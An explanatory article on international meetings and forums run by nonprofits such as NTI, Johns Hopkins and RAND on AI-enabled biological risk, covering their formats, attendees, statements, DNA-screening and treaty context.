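# International forums convened by nonprofits on AI-enabled biological risk

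## What AI-enabled biological risk is, and why nonprofits convene on it

AI-enabled biological risk is the risk that artificial intelligence helps someone cause serious harm with a pathogen or toxin, deliberately or by accident. Specialists worry most about a pandemic. Since 2023, some nonprofits, university centres and think tanks have tried to reduce this risk by holding international meetings of people who rarely work together: staff of AI companies, biologists, and officials responsible for security, health and diplomacy. The convenors are the organisations that call these meetings, set the agenda and usually write the report. They often call the subject "AIxBio".

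Their reports tend to begin with the benefits of AI in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how researchers used AI models of proteins during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. But such predictions could also help someone who wants to defeat a vaccine.

### Two kinds of AI

Two kinds of AI come up in the meetings. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is trained on a large and varied body of text and can advise on biology among many other subjects. A biological AI tool is trained on biological data, such as genomes and protein structures, and predicts or designs proteins, genes or other biological parts. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that chatbots and similar models mainly make it easier to cause harm, because they bring existing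 knowledge to more people. He argued that biological design tools mainly increase the worst harm possible, because they could let a capable group make something worse than anything in nature.

The barrier is real. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, had a lead scientist with a doctorate in virology and still failed to produce biological weapons. Sandbrink thought that an AI assistant able to troubleshoot experiments might have changed the outcome. How much it would have changed depends on tacit knowledge, or unwritten laboratory know-how. Some of this is physical skill, such as handling a pipette, which a chatbot is unlikely to pass on. But an expert could explain some of it if asked, and some comes from combining knowledge from several specialities. An AI assistant might supply much of both.

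Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 30 specialists for *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They reported great uncertainty about whether AI design tools would ever give reliable designs for anything as complex as a pathogen. Research has since partly answered that question. By September 2026, scientists had used AI to produce novel viruses, according to Guerra (2026) in *Newly created viruses are a warning*.

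Specialists also disagree about who would misuse these systems. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023) expected the first misuse of design tools to come from well-resourced groups, such as state weapons programmes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, was more worried about lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups. It thought states were unlikely to mount large biological attacks soon because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. But design tools could make the weapons more precise, so this may not remain true. Sandbrink had already warned that more predictable agents would tempt states.

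The two kinds of AI also come from different developers, which affects whom a convenor can invite. Moulange and colleagues put the computing cost of training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein tool, at about $10,000, against a reported $63 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Only a few companies can afford to train a model like GPT-4, but university groups can afford to train biological tools, and they usually publish them for anyone to download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. A convenor can therefore bring every leading developer of general-purpose models to one meeting, but there are too many developers of biological tools to do the same with them.

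### From an idea to an outbreak

To cause harm, someone has to choose or design a biological agent, acquire the materials, produce the agent in a laboratory and release it, and may fail at any of these steps. Carter and colleagues listed money, facilities, materials and laboratory skill as barriers that would remain even with a chatbot's help. Three years later, Raj Panjabi, a former head of biosecurity at the White House, judged that the physical barriers remained. Panjabi (2026) wrote in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that a model's ability to write a protocol for making a pathogen is not the same as a person's ability to make one. However, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) warns that AI could make it easier to build and deploy an agent as well as design it.

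Safeguards can act at each step:

- Design. Developers can run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, or help a person do, in a dangerous area of biology. They can train a model to refuse some requests. They can also offer managed access, letting only checked users reach a tool or dataset. All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model, because anyone who downloads it can strip the safeguards out.
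- Acquisition. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer.
- Production. Contract research firms, automated "cloud" laboratories and makers of laboratory equipment can check whom they serve.
- Release. Disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments limit the damage, as they would in a natural outbreak.

None of these is enough alone. Even a well-run evaluation does not directly measure biological risk, as NTI (2026) notes in an overview of its working group on the subject. Many of the specialists Carter and colleagues interviewed particularly emphasized the point where a digital design becomes physical material. A check there applies whichever model produced the design. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives DNA synthesis its own findings and recommendations, separate from those on general-purpose models, biological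 data and biological tools.

Panjabi argues that governments and companies have safeguards in mind for every step, but nobody has agreed in advance which warning signs should trigger which actions.

### Screening DNA orders, and the treaty

Laboratories commonly buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies. Synthesis screening is the check that some of these companies run on an order before making the DNA. They compare the order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The US government has recommended screening since 2010, but when Carter and colleagues wrote in October 2023, no country required it, and they found customer checks burdensome and inconsistent. The US executive order on AI issued that month took a first step by tying federal research money to the use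 of screened DNA. Screening has two known weak points. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the user's own laboratory, so there may be no outside supplier to screen the order. An AI-designed sequence can also differ so much from natural ones that a comparison with known threats misses it.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no verification body. It has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, so a state's compliance rests largely on its own word. Member states are still arguing about verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a working group session in August 2026 that left five negotiating days to finish a report on seven subjects, including verification, for a review conference in 2027. Delegations made progress on a proposed mechanism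 for reviewing new science but remained divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology. AI is most likely to enter the treaty's routine work through a science mechanism. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, had already held a trial of one in Trieste, with AI as the subject.

### Why private bodies took this up in 2023

In 2023 no single group knew enough to judge the risk. On 29 November the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university centre that studies epidemics and biosecurity, brought together 51 people, in Washington and by video. They included staff of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and officials from the White House and five US departments. The centre's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) concluded that developers best understood what their models could do, while biosecurity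 experts in and out of government best understood the threats. It called for a lasting forum where the two groups could share sensitive findings. The meeting hardly discussed biological AI tools.

Secrecy widened the split, because biosecurity experts hesitate to describe dangers in detail for fear of instructing the wrong person. Some of the people Carter and colleagues interviewed said this reluctance was delaying work on safeguards, but they disagreed on how to solve the problem. A few wanted the most sensitive work done inside intelligence or security agencies. One interviewee thought a formal mechanism independent of governments could best balance sharing information against the risk of leaks, which is close to the case for a nonprofit convenor.

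Private groups also acted early. Helena, a US organisation that sets up projects on global problems, began a review of biological risks in January 2023 and consulted nearly 100 experts. Helena's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* describes the two-and-a-half-day meeting that the organisation then held at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. NTI released the report by Carter and colleagues on 30 October and took it to Capitol Hill nine days later.

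That autumn, the White House issued its executive order and Britain held its first AI Safety Summit within days of each other. But the order bound only US agencies, and the summit dealt with AI in general. When NTI began planning its own forum, it wrote that no international body could coordinate work on AI and biology and that existing efforts were fragmented. NTI had an interest in saying so, as did Johns Hopkins. The timing still supports them, since the US government did not hold its first international summit on AI in the life sciences until October 2024, according to Axios' *Global summit blends AI and biotech* (2024). In September 2026, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and bioweapons.

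### The main convenors

A few organisations recur throughout this work, some as hosts and some as the source of its technical material.

- NTI runs a standing forum of more than 25 members, which NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page describes.
- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security concentrates on AI that could help start a pandemic among people, animals or plants, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page explains.
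- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank on extreme risks; Moulange and colleagues drew on its 2023 classification of biological AI tools.
- RAND, a large US research organisation, sent four people to the Johns Hopkins meeting and has a member on NTI's forum.
- CNAS and INHR, a nonprofit with a Geneva office, jointly host a dialogue of Chinese, American and other experts that deals mainly with military AI.
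- IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, is an independent body in Geneva that grew out of NTI. It distributes the Common Mechanism, a program for screening DNA orders, as NTI (2026) notes in an anniversary essay.
- Concordia AI, an AI-safety organisation in China and Singapore, leads a working group with NTI on capability evaluations.
- SecureBio, a US nonprofit, writes such evaluations. SecureBio (2026) reports contracts with the European Commission's AI Office and, before that, the US government.

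These forums draw on a small group of people. Sella Nevo of RAND, for example, took part in NTI's 2023 study, attended the Johns Hopkins meeting a month after the study's release, and belongs to NTI's forum.

### What a forum can produce

A forum cannot bind anyone, because only states can make law or amend a treaty and, without a law, only a company can change its model. In their own texts, the convenors are careful not to overstate their authority. Johns Hopkins published its conclusions as the centre's views and claimed no consensus. Fourteen organisations endorsed the 20 recommendations in INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), but the experts who worked on them took part as individuals, and CNAS, the co-host, has a policy of not endorsing such texts.

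A forum can give governments and companies material to use, often wording. In June 2024 a group within the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments and health organisations, issued a statement on AI and biosecurity. The *Statement on Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) repeats two of NTI's 2023 recommendations almost word for word.

Other meetings have different aims. NTI used one in June 2024 to work on a research agenda for safeguards. FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, reported on an exercise in which 24 senior leaders faced a fictional pandemic caused by an AI-engineered pathogen. NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) hold Track II talks, in which experts from two countries meet without speaking for their governments. They produced a joint statement from a round in Beijing. The working group of NTI and Concordia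 AI has the narrower aim of setting a minimum standard for reporting evaluation results, so that findings from one country can be interpreted in another.

The first meeting of the forum itself, which NTI held online, falls early in the sequence.

| Date | Convenor | Meeting or output |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Helena | Meeting at Bellagio and chairperson's statement |
| 30 October 2023 | NTI | Report by Carter and colleagues proposing an international forum |
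| 29 November 2023 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Washington meeting of companies, officials and biosecurity experts |
| 27–28 February 2024 | InterAcademy Partnership | Trieste rehearsal of a scientific advisory meeting for the BWC |
| April 2024 | FP Analytics | Report on the exercise held beside the Munich Security Conference |
| 10–11 April 2024 | NTI | First meeting of the forum |
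| May 2024 | INHR and CNAS | Dialogue sets up a working group on AI and biology |
| June 2024 | NTI | Meeting on a research agenda for safeguards |
| July 2025 | NTI | Public statement on biosecurity risks from the forum |
| November 2025 | NTI and CACDA | US–China Track II dialogue in Beijing |
| December 2025 | INHR | Recommendations to governments |
| March 2026 | NTI | Winter 2025–2026 scan of new AI capabilities in biology |
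| Summer 2026 | NTI and Concordia AI | Working group on capability evaluations |

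## Setting up a forum: format, rules and outputs

Before inviting anyone, a convenor has to choose between a single meeting and a standing body, decide whether to name speakers, settle who owns the final text, and divide the work between full sessions and small technical groups. These choices affect one another. An AI company might describe a weakness in its model at a closed meeting but is unlikely to sign a public statement about it. NTI's AIxBio Global Forum is a useful case because NTI published its reasoning about the structure in 2024, so readers can compare the plan with what happened.

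### One meeting or a standing body

A single workshop is cheaper and has a clear end. RAND and Helena held one, "From Risk to Resilience", in Washington on 14 and 15 January 2026. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 22 participants included AI researchers, biotechnology leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists. The organisers asked small teams to propose safeguards at different points on the path from an AI model to biological harm, such as the model's capabilities, weak points in supply chains and gaps in governance. The teams also identified what their proposals would depend on and how they might fail, then drew up preliminary roadmaps that set out who would be responsible for what. RAND published the proceedings four months later.

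This format works well if a group can make real progress on the question in two days. Its weakness is that there may be nobody responsible for checking afterwards whether the people named in a roadmap did anything.

Some one-off events have a different purpose, such as bringing in new people. On 20 October 2026, NTI announced a dialogue on biosecurity and pandemics with The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other senior figures founded by Nelson Mandela. NTI had chosen ten early-career specialists from more than 200 applicants to join them. The dialogue had not yet taken place.

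A standing body can return to a question as the technology changes, and its members have time to build some trust. But it needs staff and money every year, and it can keep meeting after it has no useful work left.

NTI chose a standing body, as its 2023 report by Carter and colleagues had recommended. On 11 January 2024 it brought together specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning, bioinformatics and security policy to outline the steps. The first full meeting took place online on 10 and 11 April. NTI reported that more than 25 people attended, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, representatives of multilateral institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States.

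That meeting mostly covered the Forum's scope, structure and first priorities. NTI's aims changed a little between January and April. It first wanted to work towards "global norms", then to promote the adoption of national and global governance mechanisms, which is more ambitious and easier to check. By April it had also added a research agenda. Two months later, the group within the Global Health Security Agenda that borrowed NTI's wording also endorsed the creation of the Forum, which gave the project some official backing.

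In early June, NTI took two papers to a meeting of more than 25 experts in Cambridge, England: a draft of the research agenda and a white paper on how to organise the Forum.

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) compares seven existing bodies, and the comparison shows a trade-off between authority and speed. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member countries, produces authoritative technical standards, but each takes about two years. The World Economic Forum is good at bringing companies and governments together, but it doesn't set standards or develop tools. IBBIS develops tools, but NTI thought its reach might be limited without official ties to the UN.

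NTI recommended that the Forum start out in a similar way to the World Economic Forum and IBBIS, as an independent international organisation. It saw three options for the longer term:

- Fold the Forum into a UN agency or another international standard-setting body. This would bring credibility and wide membership, but NTI thought countries were unlikely to agree on a new UN body for AI.
- Keep it independent. It could then stay quick and focused, but would have less influence over global norms.
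- Merge it into an existing AI initiative such as the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies. The Partnership already had the contacts, but no explicit focus on biosecurity and no UN status.

NTI leaned towards an independent Forum, with support from a growing group of willing states. It wanted the Forum to be its own legal entity with dedicated staff within two to three years, by mid-2027 at the latest. In September 2026, the Forum was still NTI's project.

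### Turning meetings into an institution

NTI had already done this once, with IBBIS. In September 2020 its co-chair and chief executive, the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, brought experts together to discuss a new international body for biosecurity and a shared method of screening DNA orders. NTI then assembled a steering group of more than 15 people from international organisations, universities, philanthropy and the biotechnology industry to advise on the body's structure and governance. It appointed Piers Millett as founding director and launched IBBIS on 15 February 2024, almost three and a half years after the first meeting, at an event alongside the Munich Security Conference.

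By then IBBIS had several things that forums usually lack. NTI had raised philanthropic money for IBBIS's initial operating costs and recruited 13 advisers from 12 countries. IBBIS also had a product, the Common Mechanism, which DNA companies could use from the day of the launch. It is a Swiss foundation, according to StiftungSchweiz's directory entry *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) Foundation*.

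A forum's product probably matters most in deciding whether it should become a permanent organisation. Somebody has to maintain screening software and help companies use it, and a permanent organisation is a sensible way to do that. The AIxBio Global Forum had no such product in 2024. It offered advice on a fast-moving subject, which is a weaker reason to set up a permanent office in Geneva.

Legally independent organizations can also involve the same people. Millett and two of the original IBBIS advisers, Suryesh Namdeo and Weiwen Zhang, are members of NTI's Forum.

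### On or off the record

Many policy meetings are not for attribution, meaning participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. This lets officials speak without committing their governments and company staff admit to problems. Biosecurity meetings have another reason for confidentiality, because detailed public discussion can itself be dangerous. In its white paper, NTI expected such information hazards to arise in discussions of biological threats, worrying outputs from AI models, or exactly how a safeguard works. It also expected companies to treat some details of their safeguards as trade secrets. NTI left the rules for handling such information to the Forum's early meetings.

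The drawback of anonymity is that outsiders cannot judge how much weight a remark deserves. After the April meeting, NTI quoted an unnamed participant who said that the benefits of AI would take investment but "the risks will come for free". NTI used the remark again in the white paper to argue that countries without advanced AI have a stake in safeguards. The argument is good whoever made it, but the remark would be stronger evidence of international support if readers knew whether the speaker was, say, a Nigerian official or an American consultant.

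As a compromise, NTI lists only the 19 Forum members who wanted to make their participation public. Readers can therefore see much of the membership, but not who said what.

### Whose text it is

A consensus text carries weight because everyone who signs it has accepted the same words. It is also cautious, because it can include only what the most reluctant signatory will accept. A convenor's summary is quicker to write and can record disagreement, but readers have to trust the convenor's account of the meeting. Johns Hopkins chose to write a summary after its November 2023 meeting and presented the conclusions as its own.

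NTI reported the 2024 meetings in its own words, then published a signed statement in July 2025. The statement had 40 signatories at publication, and the list has since grown to 43. They include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand and a member of The Elders. Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, James Diggans of the synthetic DNA maker Twist Bioscience, and two NTI staff members also signed.

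Most of the statement is about risk. The signatories warn that, without sufficient safeguards, people could be able to misuse AI within a few years to design pathogens more dangerous than those in nature. They also worry about AI agents that plan experiments and are starting to connect to laboratory equipment. They add that biological weapons could come to look more useful if AI weakens biological defences.

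The request is much vaguer. In one sentence, the signatories call on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance, technical safeguards and "other approaches", without giving any group a task of its own.

NTI makes the more specific requests in its own name, in a separate announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*.

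| Addressee | What NTI asks for | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Invest in safeguards for biological AI tools, guided by a research agenda. Promote best practices, as they develop, through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. | Whether a government has funded or required any safeguards. NTI gives no amount, deadline or minimum standard. |
| Industry | Nothing addressed specifically to AI companies. | Nothing. |
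| Scientists | Nothing directly, though funders' conditions would affect them. | Nothing directly. |
| Funders | Invest in safeguards, consider biosafety and biosecurity when awarding money, and work with the Bio Funders Compact. | Which funders have signed the Compact, and whether their grant procedures have changed. |

The request to funders is the most specific because it names an existing agreement. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) describes how NTI and CEPI, a coalition that finances vaccine development, launched the Compact in June 2024 to build biosecurity into decisions about funding research. NTI was therefore recommending an agreement it had helped create, and staff of two other founding signatories, CEPI and Sentinel Bio, had signed the statement.

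Of the Forum's 19 publicly listed members, 13 signed the statement, so it also should not be read as the Forum's agreed position. The members from Google DeepMind and RAND did not sign, but this does not show that they disagreed. They may have joined the Forum later, or their employers may discourage signing such texts. NTI also notes that affiliations are listed only for identification, so Gopal's signature does not commit Anthropic to anything.

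### Full sessions and working groups

A full session is the right place to settle a forum's aims and give it some legitimacy, since everyone hears the same discussion. It is poorly suited to designing a safeguard, because most members will not know the technical details and the few who do may be unwilling to share them with the whole room.

NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024), which NTI took to Cambridge, shows how specific technical work can be. It covers each stage of an AI model's development, from data collection to release, and then DNA synthesis. For each stage it lists possible safeguards, open questions and work already under way. One question is whether leaving pathogen data out of training would stop a biological AI tool from reproducing dangerous functions, and whether it would damage the tool's legitimate uses. Another is who would count as a legitimate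 user of restricted data, and who would decide.

The draft also shows where work was missing. NTI described research on built-in safeguards for general-purpose AI models as well developed at almost all the large commercial companies. For biological AI tools, it listed "No coordinated effort", apart from some early exploration by NTI and others. It also listed no coordinated effort on controlling those tools' training data or on safer ways of training them. Outsiders can return to a list like this a few years later and see which gaps have closed.

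NTI planned time-limited working groups, with membership based on ability to contribute, that would share their results with the whole Forum. It convened two of them online in autumn 2024 and reports that more than 50 experts took part in total.

The group that met on 25 September worked on safeguards for biological AI tools. It discussed a project to record how a design was made, so that a DNA company could better judge a customer's intentions. Members also thought screening would have to look beyond similarity to known threats and consider a protein's structure or likely function. The group that met on 17 October covered new capabilities, risk assessment and capability evaluations. Its members wanted more standard evaluations and ways for third parties to carry them out. One participant valued having specialists in DNA screening and laboratory automation in the group, because progress in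 those areas could greatly increase the risks from AI.

By September 2026, this work had led NTI to build a prototype with a company called Lattice Automation. The software attaches a signed record to a DNA or protein sequence showing how it was designed. NTI also credited the working groups with regular scans of new capabilities, a proposed framework for managed access and a method of screening what users enter into protein design tools. A third group, on evaluation practice, started in summer 2026. The list comes from NTI, and a prototype is not the same as a tool that companies use. Still, the design record went from a discussion topic to working software in about two years, and that effort would have been hard to sustain through a single workshop.

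### How forums go wrong

A statement is too general to test if a government or company could do nothing that would clearly go against it. The July 2025 statement has this problem, because a government that had adopted no safeguards could still say it was working with others on the problem. NTI says the Forum's structure keeps its statements and recommendations "focused and actionable", but the July 2025 statement seems inconsistent with that claim.

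A better defence is that the statement and the working groups serve different purposes. Scientists from China and the United States, an employee of an AI company and a former prime minister all signed the statement, and some of them would probably not have signed a text that demanded a particular law. Its vagueness is then acceptable as long as somebody does the specific work elsewhere, and NTI's list of tools is some evidence that this is happening. But the statement is weakest on what governments should require, which the tools do not cover either.

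Other meetings end with no named next step, and their reports end with a promise to "continue the conversation" but give no date, task or person responsible. NTI did better in 2024. In April it named the June meeting as the next step, and in June it promised pilot projects. That autumn it scheduled a full meeting of the Forum for December and further working group sessions through 2025. After the statement, it planned a side event at the BWC for 13 August 2025.

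When a forum names a meeting, readers also need to learn what happened there. The Forum's public list of activities has no entry for December 2024. This is weak evidence that the meeting did not take place, since the list also omits the Cambridge meeting and the autumn working groups, which NTI reported elsewhere. But the gap makes the Forum's progress harder to follow than it should be. RAND and Helena instead had participants write roadmaps before they left, which gives outsiders something to check even without a second meeting.

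The hardest failure to spot is a report that presents the host's view as the group's, because readers who did not attend usually have only one account. An exception is the meeting that NTI and RAND co-hosted at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, which each organization described separately.

NTI's account stressed that technical experts need to agree on "red lines", levels of AI capability that would create unacceptable biological risk, and that policymakers need to support them. It also described how government AI safety institutes could work with outside experts, including by taking part in NTI's own Forum. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) prioritized measurable risks. It reported support for "if–then" thresholds, under which a specified warning sign triggers a response agreed in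 advance, even if nobody can calculate the full risk. RAND's shorter web account, under the same title, suggested the World Health Organization and UN institutes as places to coordinate.

The two accounts are compatible, since a red line is a kind of threshold. But a diplomat who read only NTI's would think the experts mainly wanted political agreement on limits and a role for the Forum, while one who read only RAND's would think they mainly wanted better measurement. Both hosts could have reported accurately but given most space to the points closest to their own work.

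NTI's July 2025 announcement can cause the same confusion. Its headline is about what international experts urge, and the signed statement links to it for "recommended actions", so a hurried reader could easily attribute NTI's three recommendations to Bengio or Clark. NTI did keep the two texts separate, and the announcement makes clear that the recommendations are NTI's.

Convenors have some ways to limit their influence over the record. Giving participants questionnaires before a workshop, as RAND did in Paris, lets a host collect views that the discussion has not yet shaped. Convenors can also disclose their funding, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) did when it named the Future of Life Institute as the funder of its workshop on AI and biology. NTI's white paper goes further, proposing financial transparency and places for industry and the public sector in the Forum's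 governance. It also recommends protecting the Forum from undue influence by any one organisation, though NTI itself has the most influence over the Forum until it becomes independent.

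## Choosing who attends: China, the Global South and sceptics

A convenor influences a forum's conclusions by deciding whom to invite. Participants decide which problems come up and are the people most likely to defend the recommendations afterwards. If the convenor publishes their names, outsiders can check who attended and who was missing.

### Auditing a guest list

An outsider needs to know how the convenor compiled the list of participants before counting who is on it. If the list includes only people who agreed to be named, someone missing from it may still have attended.

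A simple count of attendees records each person's institution, its sector and the country where it is based, since lists rarely give nationality. The host's staff belong in a separate count, because they would be there anyway. Readers can then compare the totals with the meeting's purpose and check whether the people who would have to act on the recommendations attended.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a complete list for its meeting of 29 November 2023, with 51 names.

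| Sector | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 19 | White House (10), Energy (3), Defense (2), State (2), Commerce (1), Homeland Security (1) |
| AI companies | 9 | Amazon (2), Meta (2), Microsoft (2), Anthropic (1), Google DeepMind (1), OpenAI (1) |
| Host | 7 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
| Think tanks | 5 | RAND (4), Centre for Long-Term Resilience (1) |
| UK government | 4 | Cabinet Office, by video |
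| Universities | 4 | Johns Hopkins, MIT, Stanford, Yale |
| Other firms | 3 | Gryphon Scientific, Pathway Policy Group, Watson-Kelly |

About 45 participants were American and six were British, if Google DeepMind counts as British. No institution from any other country took part. That is reasonable for a meeting about new US legal requirements, and the host acknowledged that the problem would eventually need a global approach.

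The more surprising absences were domestic. Nobody came from the Department of Health and Human Services, although the meeting was about pandemics and two people attended from the White House pandemic office. Nobody came from a company that makes synthetic DNA either.

The list does not show who spoke, who declined an invitation or what anyone thought, so the health department may have been invited and sent nobody. Affiliations also go out of date. Anjali Gopal is listed under MIT, but by July 2025 she was at Anthropic, so she could count as a university researcher in one tally and as company staff in a later one.

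NTI's AIxBio Global Forum needs more caution, because the 19 people whom NTI lists are only those who chose to be named.

| Base | Listed members | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3 | Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Redeemer's University, Tech Governance Project |
| United States | 3 | RAND, Sentinel Bio, Twist Bioscience |
| China | 2 | Concordia AI (also in Singapore), Tianjin University |
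| India | 2 | Indian Institute of Science, United Services Institution of India |
| United Kingdom | 2 | Advanced Research + Invention Agency, Google DeepMind |
| Argentina | 1 | ArgIQ |
| Jordan | 1 | Applied Science University |
| Singapore | 1 | National University of Singapore |
| International bodies | 2 | CEPI, IBBIS |
| No affiliation shown | 2 | |

Seven of the 19 work for think tanks or other nonprofits, five for universities, three for funders, one for an AI developer and one for a DNA company. The other two have no affiliation shown.

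This group is far more international than the one in Washington. Seven of the 19 named members, or 37%, work in Nigeria, India, Jordan or Argentina. But the Forum has more than 25 members, so at least seven are unnamed. If they all come from rich countries, the share is 27% or less, and if they all come from poorer ones, it could exceed half.

Absence from this list is also weak evidence that a group is missing from the Forum. NTI describes the Forum as including policymakers, yet none of the named members works for a ministry. Anthropic sent staff to the first meeting but has nobody on the list. Officials and company employees probably have the most to lose from being named, so a voluntary list is likely to undercount them. The list does show that the Forum has Chinese, African, Indian, Arab and Latin American members willing to be publicly associated with it.

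### Chinese participants

Two Chinese organisations appear repeatedly in this work. Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University's biosafety centre are listed members of NTI's Forum and signed its July 2025 statement. Tse was also one of three speakers when NTI presented the statement to diplomats in Geneva, according to NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025). The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, an earlier product of this kind, set out principles for scientists' codes of conduct.

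Meetings with familiar partners are easier to arrange and can continue earlier discussions. But two organisations are a narrow sample of a country with many AI developers and a large biotechnology industry. Chinese representation was slightly wider in the NTI statement, whose signatories also included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, bringing the total from Chinese institutions to four out of 43.

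No Chinese AI company or ministry appears on the Forum's public list or among the signatories. This is a serious gap if the aim is to agree on safeguards for models that anyone can download. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that such models endanger every country and that the United States should seek common standards with China in good faith. Experts can draft such standards, but the companies releasing the models would have to follow them.

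### The INHR and CNAS dialogue

The broadest published Chinese support for recommendations on AI and biology came from the trilateral dialogue on military AI that INHR and CNAS host. Its participants include retired generals, diplomats, technical specialists and people from private companies. They form a Chinese group, an American group and a third group from Britain, Denmark, France, India, Ireland, Korea, Norway, Poland, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland.

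In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology to propose ways for governments to reduce the gravest risks without unduly limiting the technology. The group met in Thailand, in the United States and online. During 2025 it consulted other specialists at the AI for Good summit and the BWC in Geneva, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. INHR published the resulting 20 recommendations that December. They cover general-purpose and biological models, but address only harms that could have a global impact.

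| Subject | What the text asks governments to do |
|---|---|
| Training (1–3) | Train specialists in government, companies and universities. Work with developers and biosecurity experts on better testing. Encourage investors to make safety training a condition of funding AI start-ups. |
| Evaluations and industry practice (4–11) | Consult companies about future rules. Test first for the capabilities that could cause the worst harm, make those tests regular and decide what follows when a model fails. Build or oversee teams that look for weaknesses in models and fix them. Test models together with the robots and tools they work with. Share good practice, offer incentives for safeguards, study the risks of open release and consider mandates where competition prevents voluntary action. |
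| National governance (12–16) | Adopt a national framework. Name one technical contact point for security, health and AI agencies. Assess levels of risk and match policies to them, treating different kinds of model separately. Set screening rules for makers and users of synthetic DNA and for makers of benchtop synthesizers. |
| International cooperation (17–20) | Strengthen the norm against biological weapons and consider a scientific support mechanism for the BWC. Explore international agreements or institutions. Name a contact point for other governments. Share information about threats. |

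Several of these recommendations are specific enough to check, such as whether a government has a contact point or screening rules that cover benchtop machines. The recommendation on testing also includes the sensible precaution that evaluators should not confirm a danger in the laboratory if doing so could create the dangerous thing.

The text is weaker where governments and companies disagree most. It recommends only that governments consider when regulation of openly released models "might be appropriate" and that they "consider the utility" of mandates. This wording may have been needed to secure a wide list of endorsers, although INHR does not describe the negotiations.

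The list of endorsers is wide. Four of the 14 are Chinese: Concordia AI, the Tianjin centre, the Horizon Insights Center and a plant-science laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. St Petersburg State University and the United Services Institution of India also endorsed the text. But five of the 14 have people on NTI's public member list, so support from the two forums comes partly from the same people.

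Another version of the text from INHR has 15 endorsers and leaves out the Russian one, St Petersburg State University, without giving a reason. It adds Pour Demain, based in Belgium and Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia, based in Hong Kong. Claims that the recommendations have Russian support therefore need to specify the version.

### What unofficial participants can promise

Unofficial participants cannot commit their governments, but they can agree on definitions, work through a fictional crisis together, and tell officials at home what they heard. They can also sign a text on behalf of their organisation if they have its permission.

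DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of an unofficial US–China meeting on military AI, held in Thailand in May 2024. The participants planned to discuss AI and chemical and biological weapons next. The article names neither INHR nor CNAS, but the date, place and subject match their dialogue.

The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant, a former senior US official, said the useful part was going to old colleagues to "debrief over a beer". The participant could only hope that the Chinese experts did likewise: "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side". This is a real limitation, because the hosts can't tell whether the Chinese experts pass on what they heard.

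Progress was also slow. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, recalled that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. A translator could render "system" as "platform" without either side noticing. INHR's biological recommendations end with a glossary, which suggests that its working group had also learned to write definitions down.

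The former official also claimed that without such talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. That is plausible, but the official had spent years on the talks, and outsiders have little way to check the claim.

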